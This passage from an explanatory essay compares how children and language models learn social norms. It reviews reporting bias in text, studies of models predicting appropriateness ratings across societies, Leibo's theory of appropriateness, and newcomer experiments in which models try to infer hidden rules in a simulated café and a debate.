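Researchers cannot deprive children of norms to see what develops, so they would have to measure what children ordinarily experience. To support a poverty of the stimulus argument, they would need to record how often a two-year-old sees people react to violations and show that this is too little to learn from. Counting only explicit moral lessons would miss the remarks and frowns that Heyes has in mind.

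Some children are exposed to much less language than others in their first years, including many deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign. Heyes does not discuss them, but she thinks commentary requires language, so her theory predicts that they will be late to understand norms as norms, though they will copy and object to surprises at the usual age. If they showed selective, context-sensitive protest before they had much language, that would favour an inherited mechanism or an inherited motive to act jointly. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether the protest depended on having a joint activity with the person who broke the rule.

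According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Essler and Paulus (2023) found that children who understood normative language better at one and a half enforced norms more at two and a half. Heyes would expect this if talk helps build the capacity for norms. But a child with a stronger inborn interest in norms might also pay more attention to normative language, and a child who is more advanced overall might do better at both ages.

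Differences between societies could be more informative if the age at which children began to enforce norms depended on how adults raised them. The sharing experiments by House and colleagues do not settle whether children are born with a capacity for norms, because the shift toward local norms in middle childhood fits both Heyes's timetable for explicit rules and the universal norm psychology that House and colleagues infer. The children in the sorting game were at least five, and even a slowly learned capacity could be in place by that age, so researchers would need to test toddlers.

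## What can a language model learn about norms from text?

A child learning to dax can watch the bat, take a turn and see what happens when Max gets it wrong. A language model in pretraining has only text, but that text contains a lot of evidence about norms because people often write about how others ought to behave. Signs at swimming pools list the rules, a reader asks an advice columnist whether she must invite her ex-husband to the wedding, and a commuter complains online about passengers who play music without headphones. In novels, characters say the wrong thing at dinner and realize it from the silence that follows.

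In some ways, written advice is better evidence about norms than a toddler gets. When a parent says only "No!", the child has to work out which part of her behaviour was wrong and whether the rule applies to everyone. Someone who writes to an advice column describes the situation, what she did and who objected, and the columnist usually gives reasons. Scruples, a similar collection made by researchers, pairs 32,000 real-life anecdotes with a community's ethical judgments of them.

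### What writers leave out

Text is a poor record of what people ordinarily do. Someone describing a dinner party will mention the guest who ate with his hands, but not that everybody else used a fork. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this reporting bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs, and so leave out the obvious. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text therefore underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones, while impossible events hardly appear at all. This makes it harder for a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones than to recognise impossible ones.

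In large text collections, writers mention an object's colour less often when that kind of object nearly always has the same one, as *The World of an Octopus* reports. Small language models amplified this kind of reporting bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that larger models such as GPT-3 and PaLM were much better at giving an object's typical colour. Larger models may make better use of indirect evidence, such as a writer calling a car banana yellow.

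Reporting bias probably distorts what a model learns about how people usually behave more than what it learns about norms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one diner in a thousand leaves a restaurant without paying, and that people write about one in a hundred of these cases but only one in a million ordinary payments. A million diners would then produce ten reports of people who didn't pay and about one of someone who did. A model that only counted reports would wrongly learn that diners rarely pay. But the ten reports would probably also mention an angry owner or the police, so a model could still learn from them that diners ought to pay. A child has nearly the opposite problem, because she sees ordinary conduct all day but may wait a long time to see anyone break a particular rule.

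Text contains less information about norms that people seldom break or that they enforce without words. If a man stands too close to a stranger, the stranger steps back, and neither is likely to write about it. Most people could not say what the right distance is.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how much models know about unwritten rules of this sort. They used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing or reading, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average rating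 that people in the United States would give, then averaged its answers.

The researchers then calculated how far each participant's ratings and each model's estimates were from the group averages. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants. Because participants could give only whole numbers, they repeated the comparison after rounding the models' estimates.

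| Model | Average distance from the group's rating | Participants it outperformed | Participants it outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 points | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 points | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 points | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, and kissing at the movies one and a half to three points too high. Three of the four rated reading in church much less acceptable than people did. Some of this overlap comes from sampling error in the human averages, since only about 40 people rated each scenario. But the typical standard error was about 0.3 points, far too small to explain the larger mistakes.

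Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who rated reading in church were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a solitary activity. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to speak. Films and novels often show couples kissing in the back row but rarely show anyone complaining, and this reporting bias could mislead a model about the norm. These explanations are speculative, as Strimling and colleagues say, and don't fit every model. GPT-5, for instance, rated reading in church too high.

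### What agreement with the average shows

The comparison favours the models in one respect, because participants rated how appropriate a behaviour seemed to them, whereas the models predicted what the group would say. A woman who sees nothing wrong with chewing gum in church counts as inaccurate, even if she knows that most people disapprove. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mainly a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but a fairer test would also ask people to predict the average, as the researchers propose for future work.

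Predicting ratings perfectly would still be only part of learning a norm. An average rating of 3 shows that people disapprove, but not whether they would complain, frown or do nothing. A model can also predict the rating without behaving accordingly, just as an anthropologist can describe a society's table manners without feeling bound by them. In Bicchieri's terms, the models have good information about what people expect of one another, but a person who follows a norm also prefers to meet those expectations.

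A model that is accurate for one country may also know little about how norms differ between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 behaviours in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the estimated and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

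These results are compatible with the earlier ones because societies agree on many norms. If people nearly everywhere find laughing more suitable at a party than at a funeral, a model that had learned only this common pattern would do well in any single country. It could still fail to predict in which countries people mind laughter on a bus.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on everyday behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. The more often people said the problem with a behaviour was vulgarity, the better the models identified which societies objected to it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss vulgarity more explicitly in writing. If so, we would expect this pattern from reporting bias, since writers have little reason to record where reading a newspaper is normal.

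Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, or second closest, to their answers for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans had actually said. Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack knowledge about particular societies or whether the questions fail to bring it out. A child in Algiers has an advantage because almost all her evidence about how to behave comes from people around her.

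### People as pattern completers

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that human decisions work rather like a language model's predictions. They also point out how much common sense models have absorbed from human writing. In 2016, AI researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. A language model has already learned from text that somebody probably owns the phone, so a person can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

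In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that each person's brain contains a network that works like a language model, and that she acts by completing a pattern. She considers what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is, then does what such a person does in such a situation. She need not ask herself these questions in words.

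In their example, a woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect, and it would come to mind whenever she saw an apple. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she would not need a memory to know not to eat the plate, because that knowledge is already in the network.

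Norms can be explicit or implicit. Explicit norms are rules people can state, such as laws and proverbs. A newly learned explicit norm is stored as a memory and influences a person only when she recalls it into her current context. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are part of the network itself, in the long-term memory built up by repeated experience. People follow them without recalling a rule, so they can do it while distracted and struggle to explain the norms afterwards. An explicit norm can become implicit with enough practice.

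In a language model, explicit norms correspond to in-context learning and implicit norms to what training has stored in the parameters. Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to guide behavior when the two conflict, because a person can argue herself out of a rule she has to think about. They compare this with the finding that training a model to behave a certain way is more reliable than asking it to.

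In the simulation of poisonous berries, agents learned to punish others because punishing brought them reward. The new theory differs from this and from many earlier theories by also treating a sanction as information. If a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister hears nothing, but the friend learns how a prime minister ought to behave. This helps explain how a child could learn from hearing someone else scolded, and suggests why gossip and complaints in text could teach a model about norms.

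The theory has more difficulty explaining a young child's protest. A learner ordinarily revises a prediction that fails, so a child who only completed patterns could watch Max tip the board and conclude that players sometimes do that. Leibo and colleagues could answer that correcting people is itself a familiar pattern, which the child knows from hearing others say "not like that" to someone who got a game wrong. But then she must have heard enough corrections by the age of three to extend the pattern to a new game in which nobody has yet corrected anyone.

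Leibo and colleagues deliberately begin with an adult who already has her society's culture, and say that their approach has less to offer on how people develop before then. This lets them stay neutral about what is inborn. They assume that most of a person's network takes shape in early childhood, while she learns her first language, and that people who share a culture end up with much the same network. The experiments on overimitation and protest are about this early period, which the theory leaves out.

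Implicit norms are also a problem for learning from text. If people cannot state a norm, a model has to learn it from described examples, and writers may not describe enough of them. The theory predicts that models will be weaker on such norms than on rules people often discuss. The results on vulgarity fit this prediction, although Eriksson and colleagues did not set out to test it.

### Passing on culture and finding things out

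In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing or a library, that passes on what people already know. Children imitate too, but they also try to find out how the world works, and they change their minds when something surprises them.

One piece of evidence came from a task about improvising with tools. A person who wants to draw a circle without a compass could choose a ruler, which belongs with a compass in a pencil case, or a teapot with a round base, which would work. Children and adults usually chose the object that would work, but most of the models chose it much less reliably. The researchers also discussed experiments with a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Young children could explore the machine and discover its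 rule, while the models of the time struggled.

Newer models have narrowed the gap on the second kind of task. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2026) gave adults and models four objects and a machine. Learners could test any combination of objects to find out which ones worked, and whether the machine needed just one of those or all of them together. When one was enough, 48 of 51 adults got everything right. When all were needed, 34 of 51 did. GPT-5 solved all 24 trials of the first kind and 22 of 24 of the second. The weakest model, a DeepSeek chat model, solved 11 of the first kind and one of the second.

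GPT-5's result shows that a language model can work out a hidden rule by testing it, at least with only four objects. But the study did not include children, and earlier experiments suggest that preschoolers are better than adults at recognising, from evidence they are given, that a machine needs several objects together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes the abilities behind human causal learning as still elusive for AI agents. It mentions a benchmark on which smaller models improved with size but were still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

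The contrast between transmission and truth is less sharp for norms than for machines. How to dax depends only on what the players accept, so passing the rule on faithfully is most of the task. Children often put transmission first, and many kept turning the clock hand after they had seen that the bell rang without it. Still, a learner can be wrong about what a group's rules are. An etiquette book may be out of date, or may describe how people wish others behaved. A newcomer can notice this by checking the book against what people do and what they object to. A model in pretraining can compare one text with another, but it cannot check them against what people do.

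### How much text it takes

Models also learn from far more language than any child hears. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most roughly 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Developers routinely train models on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 25,000 times as many as a three-year-old who has heard 40 million.

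Frank also asked whether children and language models differ in how much they gain from each additional word. He used parents' reports of which words their children could say, covering 1,841 children between eight months and three years old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. His statistical model has an exponent for how fast evidence about words builds up with experience. If the exponent is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and if it is higher, later hours count for more. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

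Frank also trained small GPT-2 language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' exponents stayed around 1. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they use the words they know to work out new ones, which could explain the difference from children. The evidence about children comes from fitting statistical models to parents' reports, so it cannot establish the cause. The result for small models also may not carry over to much larger ones, which can learn a new word from a few examples in their input.

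Children may learn norms on a curve similar to the one for vocabulary, though not necessarily the same one. A child who already knows many rules may need less evidence to learn the next. Word counts also leave out most of what a child learns from, including the faces and actions of the people around her.

In the debate over inborn norms, the success of language models supports Heyes's view that general learning processes can extract a great deal about norms from experience. It does not show that a three-year-old's experience is enough, because the models had vastly more text than a child and hardly any of the child's other evidence.

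### When approval and disapproval act on the model

In pretraining, disapproval is only text for a model to predict. Given a story in which a man pushes to the front of a queue, the model may learn that "Excuse me, there's a line" is a likely continuation. Nobody is rebuking the model itself, and training also rewards it for correctly predicting an insult.

Post-training is the first stage at which people approve or disapprove of what the model itself has done, as an adult does by smiling at a child who shares or telling her off for hitting. In one common method, people compare different answers that the model has given to the same request and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, and then adjust the first so that it gives more of the answers that the second scores highly.

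Rating a model's answers has only a limited resemblance to correcting a child. A rating reaches the model as a number that changes its parameters, which is close to the view of sanctions as rewards that Leibo and colleagues reject for people. Raters also often follow a developer's instructions about how an assistant should answer, so they enforce standards for a role they don't have themselves. A child learns many norms from people who are supposed to follow them too, and she can object when they don't.

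Post-training also complicates the claim by Strimling and colleagues that models can learn norms from "linguistic data alone". The four models they tested had gone through post-training and could process images as well as text. Ratings from people may have made the models better at predicting what Americans find appropriate, or worse by favouring polite answers. To find out what text contributes, researchers could give the same scenarios to a model before and after post-training. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so a user's later objection to something it says affects it through the text of the conversation.

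## Can a language model learn an unfamiliar norm by watching others?

A new worker at a care home may notice that nobody sits in the armchair by the window, and that the staff frown at a visitor who does. She will probably sit somewhere else, even though nobody has told her the rule. Researchers use the term normative competence for this ability to infer from behaviour and sanctions which rules a group enforces, and to act accordingly. A language model that joined a group would have to do this from its current input.

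Language models had trouble learning unfamiliar norms from other agents in two recent experiments. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model as a newcomer in a simulated café where the others follow a hidden rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) had a model join a debate whose members refuse to share their answers with anyone who breaks a rule. The newcomers in the debate copied other agents' personal habits along with the rule, but the model tested for this in the café mostly did not mistake a habit for a rule.

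### Why the researchers invented the rules

Models already know many familiar norms from pretraining, so testing whether one joins the back of a queue would reveal little about learning. Researchers avoid the same problem with children by using made-up games such as daxing. For models, Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms, such as that everyone must leave by the left door, or that nobody may move on turns divisible by three. Wynn and colleagues used 48, such as starting every message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of both papers, helped develop the argument that groups benefit from enforcing silly rules.

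The café rules guard against recall better than the debate norms do. Models often follow some of the debate norms anyway, such as starting a reply with "Great question!", so a newcomer might comply without having learned anything. But arbitrary rules lack an obvious purpose, which often helps people work out a norm. A library visitor can guess that she should whisper because she sees people reading. A model that fails to learn an arbitrary rule might therefore still learn one with an obvious purpose.

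### A café with a hidden rule

The café is a grid of squares with six to ten agents on it, including the newcomer. At each step, the newcomer receives a picture and a text description of the scene, then moves one square or waits. It has two errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The other agents are simple programs with their own errands. All but one obey the norm, so the newcomer can see violations as well as compliance. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red cross appears on the offender for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each errand and loses 20 for each violation.

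The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its best guess at each step. It then uses its final guess on three new visits to the café and three to an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues set up these visits so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A visit counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

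| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in an unfamiliar place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best performance on each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

None of the four smaller models succeeded on more than 4% of visits. The stronger models had little trouble with the errands themselves, and Opus 5 completed 96% of them in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to work it out. Success fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a safe route through the café.

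Opus 5 succeeded 69% of the time with rules about where agents may go, but only 30% with rules about sharing doors, seats or space, such as a different exit for each shirt colour. People's best performances were also lowest on these sharing rules.

The human figure reflects only the best result on each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. They recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every person had a 41% chance of success on every norm, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The typical person may therefore do no better than Opus 5.

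The researchers also trained much simpler agents by trial and error for a million steps, with a separate agent for each norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, these agents waited on more than half of their steps and succeeded on 8% or 13% of café visits, depending on their design. Without penalties, they completed nearly all their errands but usually broke the norm. An agent that learns only to avoid punishment can do so by standing still. The toddlers who left the dumbbell alone while the angry adult was watching may likewise have learned only to avoid punishment.

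### Which evidence the models use

Li and colleagues tracked how close each model's written guess came to the real norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

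In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty. The model kept its guess until it received a penalty itself. People who tried the task said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

However, the models received the two kinds of sanction differently. The newcomer got a line of text when it had a violation mark, and its memory kept a list of its own earlier violations. Another agent's violation appeared only as a red cross in the picture, and it entered the newcomer's memory only if the model noticed the cross and mentioned it in its reasoning. The gap between learning from one's own sanctions and from other agents' sanctions may therefore be partly due to the experiment's design. Researchers could test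 this by reporting every sanction in the same words and keeping them all in memory.

Compliance is also weak evidence most of the time, since nearly any rule would allow an agent to cross the middle of the room. It is stronger evidence at the doors. If agents without a rule used three doors equally often, an agent would be three times as likely to leave by the left door under the rule "everyone leaves by the left door", and four agents in a row would be 81 times as likely to do so. An average over all compliant moves could hide learning from the few that matter. This does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in the run with the 173 moves, because each of them contradicted its guess.

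The scores for the guesses are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, did the scoring. When 30 people reviewed a sample, they agreed with about 70% of its scores and disagreed with 14%, but they saw each score and the reasons for it before giving their opinion.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) offers some evidence that stronger models learn from watching. The study placed models as newcomers in simulated group chats with hidden norms, for example that friends respond to bad exam results with dark jokes rather than sympathy. Other language models played the rest of the group and sanctioned the newcomer when it got a norm wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after a sanction 84% of the time, for instance by apologising or changing its tone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 80% of the time. Four other models, all open-weight, did so between 58% and 72% of the time. Models backed down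 after 80% of direct reproaches, but only 61% of the time when the group mocked them.

A model can apologize without having worked out the rule, so Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often the group had demonstrated the norm before the newcomer first broke it. More demonstrations went with fewer later violations for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24), but there was no reliable relationship for the other models.

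The models' usual style might also explain this result. If a norm happens to suit a model's style, the model will probably take longer to break it, so it will see more demonstrations first, and it will also break the norm less often afterwards. Comparing chats with and without an earlier demonstration would avoid this problem, and the researchers' system already generates both kinds. The models' usual style clearly mattered, since they complied 99% of the time when the group used informal forms of address but only 64% when it used formal ones.

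Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training had the model practice both choosing permitted moves and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised success from zero to 13.7%, or seven of 51 visits. The model's accuracy at judging moves under new norms rose from 53% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. But when it entered the café, its guesses about the norm still hardly changed after it saw other agents comply or receive sanctions. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

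### Copying habits along with the norm

In the debate, three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both GPT-5 Nano, know the norm and follow it. The newcomer, a small Google model called Gemma 3 4B, answers more accurately when it can read the others' reasoning. If its latest message followed the norm, the other two share their answers. Otherwise, it receives only an unhelpful reply such as "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more.

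The newcomer could not learn the norm from a memory of the last ten debates, and even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed in the same role. Wynn and colleagues therefore added an editor, a second model that studies past debates and rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. The simplest of the four versions they tried rewrites the message to match the transcripts, while the others first try to state the rule.

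The newcomer's success depended heavily on which model did the editing. Its messages followed the norm 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. It did best when a message only needed an extra symbol or phrase (61%), and worst when it needed a word an exact number of times (17%). An editor could learn that the word "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount, so some of these failures may not be failures to learn the norm. Comparing these results with those of a newcomer that had been told the rule would show how many.

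Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced, such as including a star or a made-up word. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it also copied. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The editor identified this norm, but concluded that messages also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the editor concluded that the rule was to say "velmish". Editors designed to pay attention to sanctions copied fewer habits, but still copied some.

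Many of the models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm, partly because a message counted as overimitation if it included any of the habits. Suppose a group has one norm and three habits, and a newcomer copies each of the four half the time, independently of the others. The newcomer would follow the norm in 50% of its messages and copy at least one habit in 88% of them, despite having no preference for the habits.

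Some of the editors' instructions also encouraged copying or made the norm harder to learn. The simplest editor was instructed to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, so it was following instructions when it reproduced a star. Another had to write plain text without special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol. A third received the group's messages without author labels, which made it harder to notice that a habit belonged to one member.

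### What copying costs

At first, copying a habit had no downside for the newcomer, because the group shared its answers whether or not the message contained an unnecessary star. If it was unclear which part of a message would get a reply, the newcomer had good reason to include everything. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and replaced the habits with long ones, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least 12 numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its editor about the limit.

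Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of editor and model. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best editor, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of words for the answer and the norm. Their evidence is that scores fell most for the combinations in which the model had copied the most habits before.

This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the copying from the fall in scores. The newcomer's standard instructions had already asked for fewer than 200 words, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although enforcing it more strictly may have lowered scores. The long habits could also have lowered scores even if the newcomer didn't copy them. An editor looking for a lightning bolt had to find it among sonnets and numbered lists, and might have missed the norm. To tell these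 explanations apart, researchers would need to count how often the newcomer copied the long habits, and to test the limit and the habits separately.

### Are children more selective?

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who copy unnecessary actions because they take them for norms, and copy them less when doing so causes a loss. They did not test any children. The evidence about loss comes from the 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, where copying destroyed someone else's property. The newcomer in the debate lost only some of its own words by writing a sonnet, and children have kept copying useless steps even when they lost a reward by doing so. It is therefore uncertain whether children would be more selective than the models in the debate.

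The newcomer also cannot see why the others refuse to answer, so its situation is closer to Horner and Whiten's opaque box than to the clear one, and copying everything is a sensible way to start. It could then leave out the star and, if the others still answered, drop the habit. A newcomer that never tried this over 50 questions would miss useful information, though a cautious one might decide that the test was not worth the risk of a refusal.

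Young children also mistake one person's habits for rules, as some three-year-olds seemed to do with the snail shell. Such a child might well think "velmish" was compulsory after hearing one group member say it several times. Psychologists treat these mistakes as a sign that children are ready to learn norms, and Wynn and colleagues agree that overimitation can be such a sign in children. If it is, a model's copying of habits does not by itself show that the model cannot learn norms.

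### Why the two experiments disagree

Li and colleagues ran their own test of whether models confuse habits with norms. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had always succeeded and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol never named the habit as the norm, but the habit sometimes affected what it learned. It still succeeded on every visit for six of the eight norms, but did worse on the other two, which both forbade using a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

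The results may disagree partly because the models differ. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the small models in the debate, and in the group chats only the two most capable models showed signs of learning from demonstrations. But capability cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the combinations in the debate that followed the norm best also copied the most habits.

Sanctions were also more informative in the café. A red cross followed a single move, so it had few possible causes. A refusal in the debate followed a whole message, which could be wrong in its length, its wording or any of its symbols. The café newcomer was also told that a red cross marked a violation and that its goal was to infer the norm. The debate newcomer was told only to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others would not engage, although the editors had more information.

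The consequences of copying also differed. Pausing after every move would slow the café newcomer down and lose it points, while adding a star to a message carried no penalty. For norms about how to move, everyone else habitually left by the same door, but the newcomer had been told which door to use, so it had a reason not to copy them. The researchers chose norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, so the test shows how it handles a distraction under favourable conditions. It might be easier to mislead when it is less sure of the norm.

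The two experiments also measured different things. In the debate, Wynn and colleagues counted what the newcomer's messages contained. In the café, Li and colleagues looked at whether the model named the habit as the norm and whether it broke the real norm. A newcomer could copy a habit without thinking it was a rule, or believe in a rule that did not exist without ever breaking the real one. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) also questions whether matching behaviour is enough to show that a group has a norm. It is about groups of models that discuss how to act and then decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and it draws on Bicchieri's work on asking people what they expect of one another.

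By the second measure, models in the café also invented rules. Li and colleagues broke each model's final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. For Claude Opus 5, the most successful newcomer, 43% of the rules were neither stated nor implied by the real norm. In one run, it worked out how the queue bent to the left of the counter, but also concluded that agents must use a certain exit and keep clear of certain areas. Extra rules like these lower a newcomer's score only if they stop it from finishing its errands or lead it to break the real norm. Opus 5 could therefore succeed while following pointless rules, much as a child can tap a box with a stick and still get the reward. The experiments disagree less than their main results suggest, since models in both added rules that nobody enforced.

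### A test for children and models

No published study seems to have given children and language models the same unfamiliar norm to learn. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that process images as well as text, but on cognitive tasks. The closest match is a grammar study, *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), which repeated with language models an experiment that Schuler and colleagues had run with children and adults. Learners were taught nine made-up nouns, some with a regular plural ending and some without, and then formed plurals of new ones. Children tended to apply a single rule throughout, whereas adults used the ending in proportion to how often they had encountered it. Using the same task let researchers test which of these patterns the models followed.

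Researchers could adapt the café or the debate in the same way. Suppose children and models watch several people open a box. People ring a bell first, and anyone who forgets gets no prize. One person also claps, which makes no difference. Each child or model then has a turn, and afterwards watches a puppet leave out either the bell or the clap. A learner who copies both actions but objects only to the missing bell has distinguished the norm from the habit, while one who objects to both omissions has mistaken the habit for a norm. The researchers could then penalize clapping, for instance by letting part of the prize disappear while the person claps.

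The newcomer had no way to correct anyone in the café or the debate, so neither experiment could measure protest. A new experiment would need to allow correction and also use a new game, because a model may have read how children behaved in psychologists' published experiments with puppets and puzzle boxes.
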